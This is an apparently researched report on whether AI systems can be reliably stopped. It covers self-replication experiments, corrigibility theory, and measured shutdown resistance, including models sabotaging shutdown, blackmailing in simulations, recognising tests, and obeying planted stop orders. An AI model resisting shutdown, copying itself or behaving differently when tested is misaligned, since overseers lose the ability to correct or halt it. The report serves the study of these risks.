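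If other cloud companies also host the model, its developer may not be able to stop it alone. A host that has the weights can keep serving the model after the developer shuts down its own servers, and users who lose access at one host can open an account at another. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to keep control of access and to plan carefully for partners who hold the weights.

When an agent's parts belong to different firms, stopping one part may only delay the agent. If the developer of the model behind the valve-buying agent cuts the agent off, the harness still has the full record of the task and can send it to another developer's model to carry on. Perez concludes that no single company can stop such a system entirely, and that nobody has legal authority over all of it.

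A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Stolen weights are even harder to deal with, because a thief has reason to hide the copies and the developer may not know they exist.

### A thousand copies

Suppose a stop order works on any one copy 99.9 per cent of the time, and a company orders 1,000 copies to stop. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them stop is:

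0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system, and a stop order fails independently on each copy about once in 1,000 times. At least one copy will keep running 63 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of stopping them all, the company would need an order that fails on any one copy only about once in 100,000 times. Repeating the order helps if the cause of failure is temporary, such as a dropped connection. After two independent attempts, the chance that every copy has stopped rises to 99.9 per cent. But repeating the order will not stop a copy that is missing from the company's list.

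A central control point changes the result. Suppose all 1,000 copies must check with one service before they answer, as OpenAI's servers do with Control Room, and that service fails to pass on one stop order in 1,000.

| | 1,000 separate stops | One central stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every copy stops | 37% | 99.9% |
| Average number left running | 1 | 1 |
| What a failure looks like | Usually one or two copies left | All 1,000 copies left |

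The average is the same because the central service rarely fails, but when it does, every copy keeps running. If a single remaining copy could cause a disaster, the central stop is far better. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of copies, the two arrangements are equally good on average, but with the central one, all the harm comes at once when the service fails. A central stop also lets one mistaken order halt every customer's work, and lets an attacker who takes over the service keep every copy running.

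### How railways coordinate a stop

Railways faced a similar problem within a single train. In 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which let the driver slow the whole train from the locomotive. A British law of 1889 had already allowed the government to demand continuous brakes that also came on automatically if the connection between carriages broke. Such brakes combine central control with a fail-safe default in each carriage. AI copies could have the same combination if each needed a permission that expired unless a central service renewed it, though this would not help if the service kept renewing permissions by mistake.

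Stopping one train endangers the train behind it. Perez, who uses the railway as his model of a networked stop, describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules. The rear guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Modern crews can instead clip a wire across the rails. The signalling system then registers that stretch of track as occupied and sets the signals protecting it to danger.

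When several firms run a valve-buying agent, a customer who stops it should also be able to alert the supplier and any other agents working on its instructions. All of them should pause if they can't confirm that the job is still authorised. None of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed fully sets out how to coordinate a stop.

People who stop one part of a network also need to know what that part was doing for the rest. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A cloud company could make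 a similar mistake by shutting down one agent's server if that server also ran the program limiting another agent.

The comparison is limited because a railway's signalling system shows which stretches of line have trains on them, one rule book can bind all the staff, and a train can't make another train.

### Can an AI system copy itself?

A model that could copy its own weights and install them elsewhere without permission would escape the company hosting it. AISI tracks the skills this would take with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining computing power, copying out the weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. The first five models tested, in 2025, could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks or to set up agents that would last, and the researchers judged that the models posed no credible threat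 of self-replication.

AISI tests these skills separately, in a sandbox with simulated payment and cloud companies where possible. A model that fails the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them. By late 2025 models had improved at several of the skills, though AISI stresses that this was only in controlled, simplified environments.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a web application, find a password, copy a model and its harness onto the machine and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights), succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting runs in which it refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, but it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights.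 In a longer test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the copies continued to Finland and then India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

These targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw, no other defences and a password stored where the agent could find it. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address. Outside the experiment, the agent would have to find a vulnerable server with chips powerful enough to run the model, and Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck.

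If such targets were unlimited, copying would outpace most human responses. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeeded, one copy would become 1,000 in about a day. The success rate fell to about 6 per cent in tests where each agent also had to launch the next one, and at that rate reaching 1,000 copies would take about five days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

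Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In their tests for Anthropic, a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of device. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed all the steps in sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

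They also expect such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, defenders would still have to remove about 21 per cent of the copies each day to keep the total from growing.

These experiments don't show that such an outbreak is close. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports critics' objection that the model controlling the experiments ran elsewhere. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the likelihood is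 unknown but not zero.

An AI system that can replicate itself may not try to. Air and colleagues cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as finding no spontaneous attempts, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic work settings without instructing them to replicate. More than half tried to when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. A criminal could also tell a model to spread, as researchers have done, so the risk does not depend only on what models do without being told.

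For now, self-replication is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Qwen's weights are public, so the agent didn't have to steal them to make copies, and in some runs it downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. A hosted model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre.

### How long do closed models stay ahead?

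The tests by Air and colleagues also give a rough measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by early May Qwen3.6-27B had matched its 33 per cent success rate, a lag of two months at most. None of the open-weight models tested came near the 81 per cent success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. The lag behind the best closed model was therefore already about three months and growing.

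This evidence comes from one task with a few dozen attempts per model. The closed models had to install a larger model than Qwen3.6-27B did, and they used a different harness. The lag could be much longer for other skills.

If open-weight models eventually match closed ones, however long that takes, a mandate on hosted services can fully cover each dangerous skill only for a limited time. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. For six months, the mandate covers every model with that skill, apart from stolen copies. After that, it covers a shrinking share of the copies in use as people download the open-weight model. The mandate would still cover the newest and most dangerous skills, and the six months are useful if software companies spend them fixing the flaws that the skill exploits.

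### MIRI's proposals for a wider halt

Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), start from the chips that every copy needs. They want governments to be able to halt the training and use of dangerous models, and any further training that could make existing models more capable. They rate the readiness of the technology for each measure as high (no technological hurdles), medium (significant work needed) or low (no working prototype).

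| Measure | Readiness | Copies it could help control |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments and inspect data centres | High | Those in large data centres |
| Move AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium | Those in large data centres |
| Protect weights against theft | Medium | Those that nobody has stolen yet |
| Limit the release of dangerous open models | High | Those that nobody has published yet |
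| Build models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Stolen ones |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low | Those on home machines |

Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system to its hardware in an emergency, for instance through its internet address. Cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms could check customers' identities more strictly to stop it from acquiring resources. RepliBench gives this some support, since the models it tested had trouble with such checks. Stock markets and power grids would have circuit breakers to stop failures from spreading. Barnett and colleagues also suggest studying whether governments could, as a last resort, shut down parts of the electricity grid, disable electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons or use cyberweapons.

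It is doubtful that these last measures would work. Barnett and colleagues say that finding a rogue system might be effectively impossible, and that it is unclear whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, speaking to ITPro about AI, said, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." A blackout would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, and copies outside the area would keep running.

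The proposals also threaten civil liberties, since they include tracking the location of key AI researchers, monitoring researchers' computers and possibly monitoring personal computers too. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the programme would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI development, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures. That is a good argument for guarding weights and inspecting large data centres early, but a weaker one for tracking researchers, which would intrude on people who may never build anything dangerous.

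A stop is also hard to enforce across borders, because a country outside an agreement can host copies that all the others have banned. Barnett and colleagues think a halt to the production of new AI chips would be easier to enforce, because only dozens of advanced factories make them and rival states could check that those factories had stopped. But existing chips would still work, so the halt could slow the development of new models without stopping copies that are already running.

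### Which copies can a mandate govern?

An off-switch mandate can govern a model that one company serves from its own data centres. The company can build a central stop, and a regulator can test it.

A mandate can also work for a model hosted by several cloud companies, but only if it binds the hosts as well as the developer. H.R. 9917 would bind some hosts but exempt those that earn less than $500 million a year from a model. A better rule would bar a developer from giving a model's weights to any host that had not agreed to stop the model on request and shown in a joint drill that it could. Hosts in countries where the law didn't apply could accept the same terms by contract.

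If an agent's parts belong to different firms, a mandate can ensure that each firm is able to stop its own part, but the agent may keep running unless one of those firms controls something the agent can't replace, such as the only account that can pay for valves. A regulator could require the deployer to identify that firm in advance and keep a working way to contact it at any hour.

A mandate can't govern weights that are already public or stolen. But it can require developers to guard weights against theft and to consider, before publishing a model, that they will never be able to stop it afterward. It can also require cloud companies to cut off customers who run a banned copy on rented machines. If the copy runs on the thief's own computers, the people it attacks will have to defend themselves until the police find it.

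## Why might a system that foresees a stop act to prevent it?

A reactor has no model of its scram system, so it behaves the same way whether or not the control rods are about to drop. An AI agent may predict when somebody is likely to use its off-switch and choose its next action accordingly. Researchers have studied the consequences mostly with simplified mathematical agents, which rank possible outcomes and choose the action with the best average result. In this literature, an agent "prefers" whatever it ranks higher, which doesn't imply that it has feelings or a will to live.

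### Why most goals favour staying on

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For example, an agent that buys cooling valves can't finish an order after its owner switches it off. If its only goal is to finish the order, it has a reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own existence.

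The argument is less convincing for an agent with more than one goal. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may also value respecting people's wishes, which could outweigh the benefit of staying on. He adds that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would often have less reason to continue, because a catastrophe would frustrate many goals.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the argument more precise in 2023. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that would have led to the best behaviour during training. For any such goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, they construct a second goal by swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the agent can keep revisiting. The second goal favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the distant future. Each additional state of this kind yields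 another such goal, so goals that favour shutdown are a small minority when there are many of these states.

Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what most possible goals would favour reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

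These are good objections to a confident prediction that AI systems will resist shutdown, but they matter less for the design of an off-switch. A plant engineer installs an emergency trip without proof that the cooling will fail, and then expects evidence that the trip will work. An AI off-switch similarly calls for evidence that the system would comply, and doubts about whether it would resist don't provide that.

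### What a corrigible agent would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the property that designers want. An AI system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They wanted such a system to:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
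- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

This is far more than anyone requires of a feed valve, which has to close but doesn't have to repair its own wiring. The last requirement also covers any new systems the agent creates. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) therefore distinguishes whether an agent decides to obey from whether it and all its subagents have shut down. The valve-buying agent could obey a stop order while a second agent it had started kept buying valves.

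One early approach, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being stopped. If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the designer adds 8 to the value of shutting down. The agent then gains nothing by preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button. But it also has no reason to repair a broken button. According to the LessWrong article *utility indifference*, researchers now believe one version of the method is flawed. In that version, the compensation grows as the agent's prospects after the button press get worse, which could reward the agent for making them worse.

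### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for an agent to leave its off switch alone. The agent in their game aims only to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

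Suppose the valve-buying agent finds a bulk offer. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the purchase would be worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance that it would cost the owner 20:

acting at once: (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4

deferring to an owner who judges correctly: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

Deferring is worth more because the owner blocks the bad purchases. Now suppose the owner errs with probability *e*, whether the purchase is good or bad:

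deferring: 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − (0.2 × *e* × 20) = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result: if the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly. An agent that is certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs.

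The agent's tolerance for human error shrinks quickly as its confidence rises:

| Agent's confidence that the purchase is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An agent that was 95 per cent confident would narrowly prefer to bypass a person who erred one time in ten, the rate HSE assumes for plant operators. Its confidence might also be misplaced, in which case it would bypass the person when it should not.

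An agent should sometimes ignore its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But by the same reasoning, an agent could treat an adult's order as a mistake. Designers could make the agent less certain of what people want, but an agent that is too uncertain is not much use.

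The result depends on the agent aiming to benefit the human and treating the button press as evidence about that benefit. If it regarded the press as a random event, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows what happens if a programming error gives the agent the wrong goal. In his example, the error occurs in 5 per cent of cases and causes a loss of 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5, while the most the human can gain from the game is 2. An off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. If the designer instead hard-codes the shutdown so that it happens whatever the agent's goal, the human can again gain on average.

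Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their game, which lets the agent learn about the human's wishes only from the human's decision. If the agent could learn from another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Later work relaxes some of the game's other simplifications. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, found a problem in how developers collect data on human preferences. They usually make a person choose the better of two answers, even when the person can't rank them. That person may choose differently on different days, and so look more error-prone to the agent than they are. In the game, this would give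 the agent less reason to defer.

### Learners that people keep interrupting

An agent can also learn to avoid interruption without foreseeing it. Suppose a warehouse robot learns by trial and reward. It gets 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting one indoors, but on half its trips outside, staff turn it back and it gets nothing. Outdoor trips therefore average 5 points, so if the robot learns from the rewards it actually receives, it learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

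Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved that some learning methods avoid this problem. Q-learning, a standard method, values each step by the best action that could follow it, even if a different action did. A robot using it would still value the outdoor trip at 10, because the best next action was to carry on to the box. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually followed, so it has the problem, but they showed that it can easily be modified to avoid it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the remedy roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

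The proof holds only if people limit how often they interrupt, since the robot has to finish some trips to learn their value. It also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model can learn what an off-switch does from its training text, and an agent that plans ahead can work out what it would lose from a stop before anyone has stopped it.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied agents that do plan ahead. His agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose it values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 2:

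| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Average value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents | 10% | 9.2 |
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 6 |
| Causes | 90% | 2.8 |

An agent that values carrying on more than being shut down will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that values shutdown more will cause a press. Thornley proved that this holds however small the difference in value, so only an agent with no preference either way leaves the button alone. He also showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Benavoli and colleagues note that his work also implies an agent may give up some value now to control the button later.

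The first theorem uses six assumptions. Five are familiar principles of consistent choice, such as the rule that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem depends most on the sixth, which is that the agent cares about what happens after it tampers with the button but not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad questions whether this applies to an agent that someone has asked to stop. His dog wants to eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is also new evidence that carrying on could be dangerous. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without being willing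 to cause a disaster.

This offers some reassurance about human extinction, which is Thorstad's subject, but less about the smaller harms that off-switch mandates must also address. An agent that cares about its owner's wishes may still decide that the owner will be glad to have the valves once they arrive.

Thornley proposes removing the preference. He and his colleagues trained simple agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. The agents collected coins in a small grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. An ordinary agent learns to press the button if a longer game offers more coins. Their agents learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

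Thorstad objects that the agent's potential loss has no upper limit. If the short game offers one coin and the long one 100, the agent averages about 50, while an ordinary agent gets 100. This loss would be serious for an agent that has to decide for itself how long to run, but it matters less if the operator decides, as plant operators do with a reactor. The bigger uncertainty is whether training that works in a small grid would also work for an agent that handles contracts and credentials.

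### Why no fixed penalty is enough

Benavoli and colleagues explain that a fixed bonus for obeying a stop order eventually fails, because the agent can gain more by disobeying once it has enough tasks left to complete. If the agent has one task worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. If disobeying lets it complete three such tasks, it could gain up to 30, and a bonus of 11 is too small. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, which may have no limit.

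An infinite bonus would make the agent score good and bad ways of doing its job the same, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5.

Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares options on obedience first and uses task performance only to break ties. It ranks obeying and achieving nothing above disobeying and completing a million tasks, but among obedient options it still chooses the one that does the task best. What counts as obedience has to depend on the current instruction. If the training data doesn't record whether people wanted a shutdown at the time, the agent learns to favour shutting down or continuing according to which people chose more often.

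The proposal assumes that somebody can build this ranking into an agent. Benavoli and colleagues leave that to future work and explain that an agent would have trouble learning such a ranking from examples. An agent that put obedience above everything might also neglect its work to keep checking whether it had missed an order, and it would be an easy target for an impersonator.

The argument against a fixed bonus applies only if the number of tasks is unlimited. The valve-buying agent has a budget and a short list of jobs, so a finite bonus could exceed anything it might gain by disobeying. This gives designers another reason to limit how much an agent can do in one session.

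### An agent that aims to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the agent's first goal and useful work its second. He builds on similar ideas by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any agent capable enough to worry its developers can break out and press the button. The outer one is as strong as possible. An agent that can't reach the button does the useful work instead.

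For example, the developer could set up a public website and shut the agent down as soon as it visits the site. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access could then achieve its first goal immediately. If OpenAI's agents had been given this goal and such a website in July, they might have shut themselves down on reaching the internet, three days before the first theft from Hugging Face.

Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous AI if four conditions held:

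1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI with abilities between the two before they try a more powerful one.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AI.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong". The third again depends on the agent's preferences. An agent trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it finished its work. It might also create other AI systems to make sure the shutdown had succeeded. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would not cause its own shutdown, partly because an agent that wants to be stopped has a reason to provoke people into stopping it. It might, for example, order unneeded valves.

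The fourth condition depends on the developers. Conitzer worries that they would respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the agent kept working. OpenAI's decision in July to resume testing two days after taking the software repository offline suggests that the worry is realistic. Even so, plant engineers would recognise an advantage in the proposal, since an agent that proves more capable than its developers expected will probably stop.

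### Taking away the option

A plant-style guarantee depends on things an inspector can check. The spring closes the feed valve when the air pressure fails, whatever is happening in the vessel. The results about agents depend on what the agent values or believes. In those results, an agent defers if it wants what its owner wants, or obeys if it ranks obedience first. No inspector can yet look inside a large model and confirm that such a condition holds. Good behaviour in trials is also weak evidence, because an agent that foresees a stop may recognise a test.

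The more a stop depends on the agent's preferences, the harder it is to guarantee. If the model has to stop itself, the stop depends entirely on those preferences. If the harness stops the model but the agent could edit the harness, the stop works only if the agent chooses not to edit it. OpenAI's Control Room depends very little on the agent's preferences, provided the agent can't alter it or find another server.

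Thornley's example also shows why separation helps. His agent tampers only because tampering lowers the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent. If the agent can't change that chance, all three options are worth 6, and it gains nothing by tampering even though it would still rather carry on.

Deterrence is less reliable. Suppose the harness treats any tampering as a trip condition and stops the agent in 95 per cent of attempts. Tampering is then worth 2.4 to the agent:

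(0.05 × 10) + (0.95 × 2) = 2.4

Tampering is therefore worth much less to the agent than leaving the button alone, which has an expected value of 6 when the chance of a press is 50 per cent. But if the agent learns that a press is 99 per cent certain, leaving the button alone is worth only 2.08, and tampering becomes the better choice. The deterrent therefore fails when the agent knows a shutdown is imminent. To avoid this, the harness or inference server should stop the model without warning it first, and handle any wind-down itself.

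## Do AI systems resist shutdown, and what design follows?

The theorems predict when an idealised agent would resist being stopped. When researchers tried to stop real language models, the results ranged from complete compliance to sabotage in nine runs out of ten, sometimes for the same model when the instruction was reworded.

### A quiz with a shutdown warning

Schlatter and colleagues, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, ran the best-known experiment. In more than 100,000 trials, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

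Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate to zero for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to comply even if it could not finish its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the model was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Perez cites rates of up to 97 per cent for some models even with an instruction to allow shutdown.

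Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. The company's researchers rebuilt the test for their own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless attempts to save work.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
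| In advance, that it might get a warning and must comply | 84% |
| That shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each also complied in all 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task and did not know which instruction took priority. If the models had been trying to survive, the threat of replacement should have made a difference.

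Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions and still found some resistance, which suggests that ambiguity does not fully explain it. Google DeepMind replied that Palisade's wording was less effective than Google DeepMind's in the rebuilt test too. But Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted clear instructions most.

Commenters under the post raised the more basic objection that an agent that avoids shutdown to finish a task is doing what the theory predicts, and that an explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning only for now. One of the researchers replied that a goal a user can override with a sentence is much less worrying than one a model keeps across tasks. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the quiz and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

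These are good reasons not to infer a survival drive. They are less reassuring to anyone relying on an off-switch, because an agent that has misread its instructions is still running. Google DeepMind itself warns that developers can't be sure their instructions cover every situation an agent will meet.

### Does it happen in ordinary work?

The setting of a test matters as much as its wording. Perez reports that leading models blackmailed an executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs when Anthropic put them in a simulated company that planned to decommission them. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in more ordinary workplace scenarios, which contained no malicious instructions and always left a safe way to do the job. The agents resorted to blackmail in only 0.3 per cent of the scenarios designed to test for it.

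Agents took a risky action 15.8 per cent of the time in scenarios where they faced shutdown or new restrictions, compared with 26 per cent in scenarios that tempted them to take a shortcut. The 15.8 per cent figure covers whatever risky action each scenario tested for, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, so it does not measure how often agents disabled a stop. Another language model judged which actions counted as risky.

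The models in these experiments are now old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones, including Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each off partway through, inserted a stop order and noted how the model responded. The model could check a digital signature on the order before deciding whether to stop, postpone or refuse.

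Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks and 3.6 per cent on another, Terminal-Bench 2. In recorded sessions with real developers, the rate was 1.4 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and planted false stop orders in files the agents read as part of their work. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

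| Model | Disobeyed a signed order | Disobeyed an unsigned order | Obeyed a planted order, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The three models that most often disobeyed signed orders all come from developers that publish their models' weights, so a mandate would have little effect on many of the copies.

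Some models kept working after checking the signature on the shutdown order. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the order was genuine. Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it treated the order as a deadline and hurried to finish, a mistake much like that of pilots who continue an unstable landing approach.

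These tests measure only how a model responds to a shutdown order after receiving it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operator out of giving the order would get a perfect score. They also tested models only on software tasks with goals set by users. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might behave differently.

### Agents that stop for anyone

The last column of the table shows the opposite failure, obeying a planted order. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom disobeyed a real order, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 obeyed every signed order on these tasks, ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned ones and obeyed only one planted order, which looks like caution about who was asking. The exact rates are uncertain because each model received only 32 planted orders, all with the same wording. But the trade-off is plausible, because without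 a way to check the source, a model that is quicker to stop for its owner will probably also be quicker to stop for an impostor.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-week trial in which the agent took orders from a stranger. Twenty researchers tried to make agents with email accounts and their own machines misbehave. The impostor first changed his display name, but the agent noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused him. He then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, and it accepted him as its owner. The deletion of the agent's files is better documented than its shutdown. Shapira and colleagues write in one place that the agent complied with the shutdown order and in another only that it began preparing to shut down.

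The same agent could also misjudge whether it had stopped. After a researcher berated it over a real privacy breach, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then responded to the next person who wrote to it. Its harness gave it no way to block incoming messages.

### Why a pass rate can mislead

In the developer sessions, four of the seven models obeyed all of their roughly 3,000 stop orders. By the rule of three, that would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. But the tests came from only 50 sessions, each reused many times, so they are much weaker evidence than stop orders in 3,000 separate sessions would be.

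A larger problem is that an AI agent's failure rate can depend on when it is told to stop, whereas a corroded valve is as likely to stick at the start of a batch as at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a session to 6.1 per cent near the end, when there was more finished work to lose. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it questioned fewer of the later orders. A failure rate averaged over random moments would therefore mislead an operator who stops agents mostly near the end of a task.

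A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose it always stops when it recognises a drill but stops only half the time otherwise, and that it recognises 99 per cent of drills:

measured failure rate = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The operator sees one failure in 200 drills and expects the same rate in an emergency, but the true emergency rate is one in two. If the next version recognises 99.9 per cent of drills, the measured failure rate falls to one in 2,000, while the emergency rate stays at one in two. Running more drills would only increase the operator's confidence in the wrong figure.

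Models are already fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked which were which. A model's score is, in effect, how often it rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored from 76 to 89 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families.

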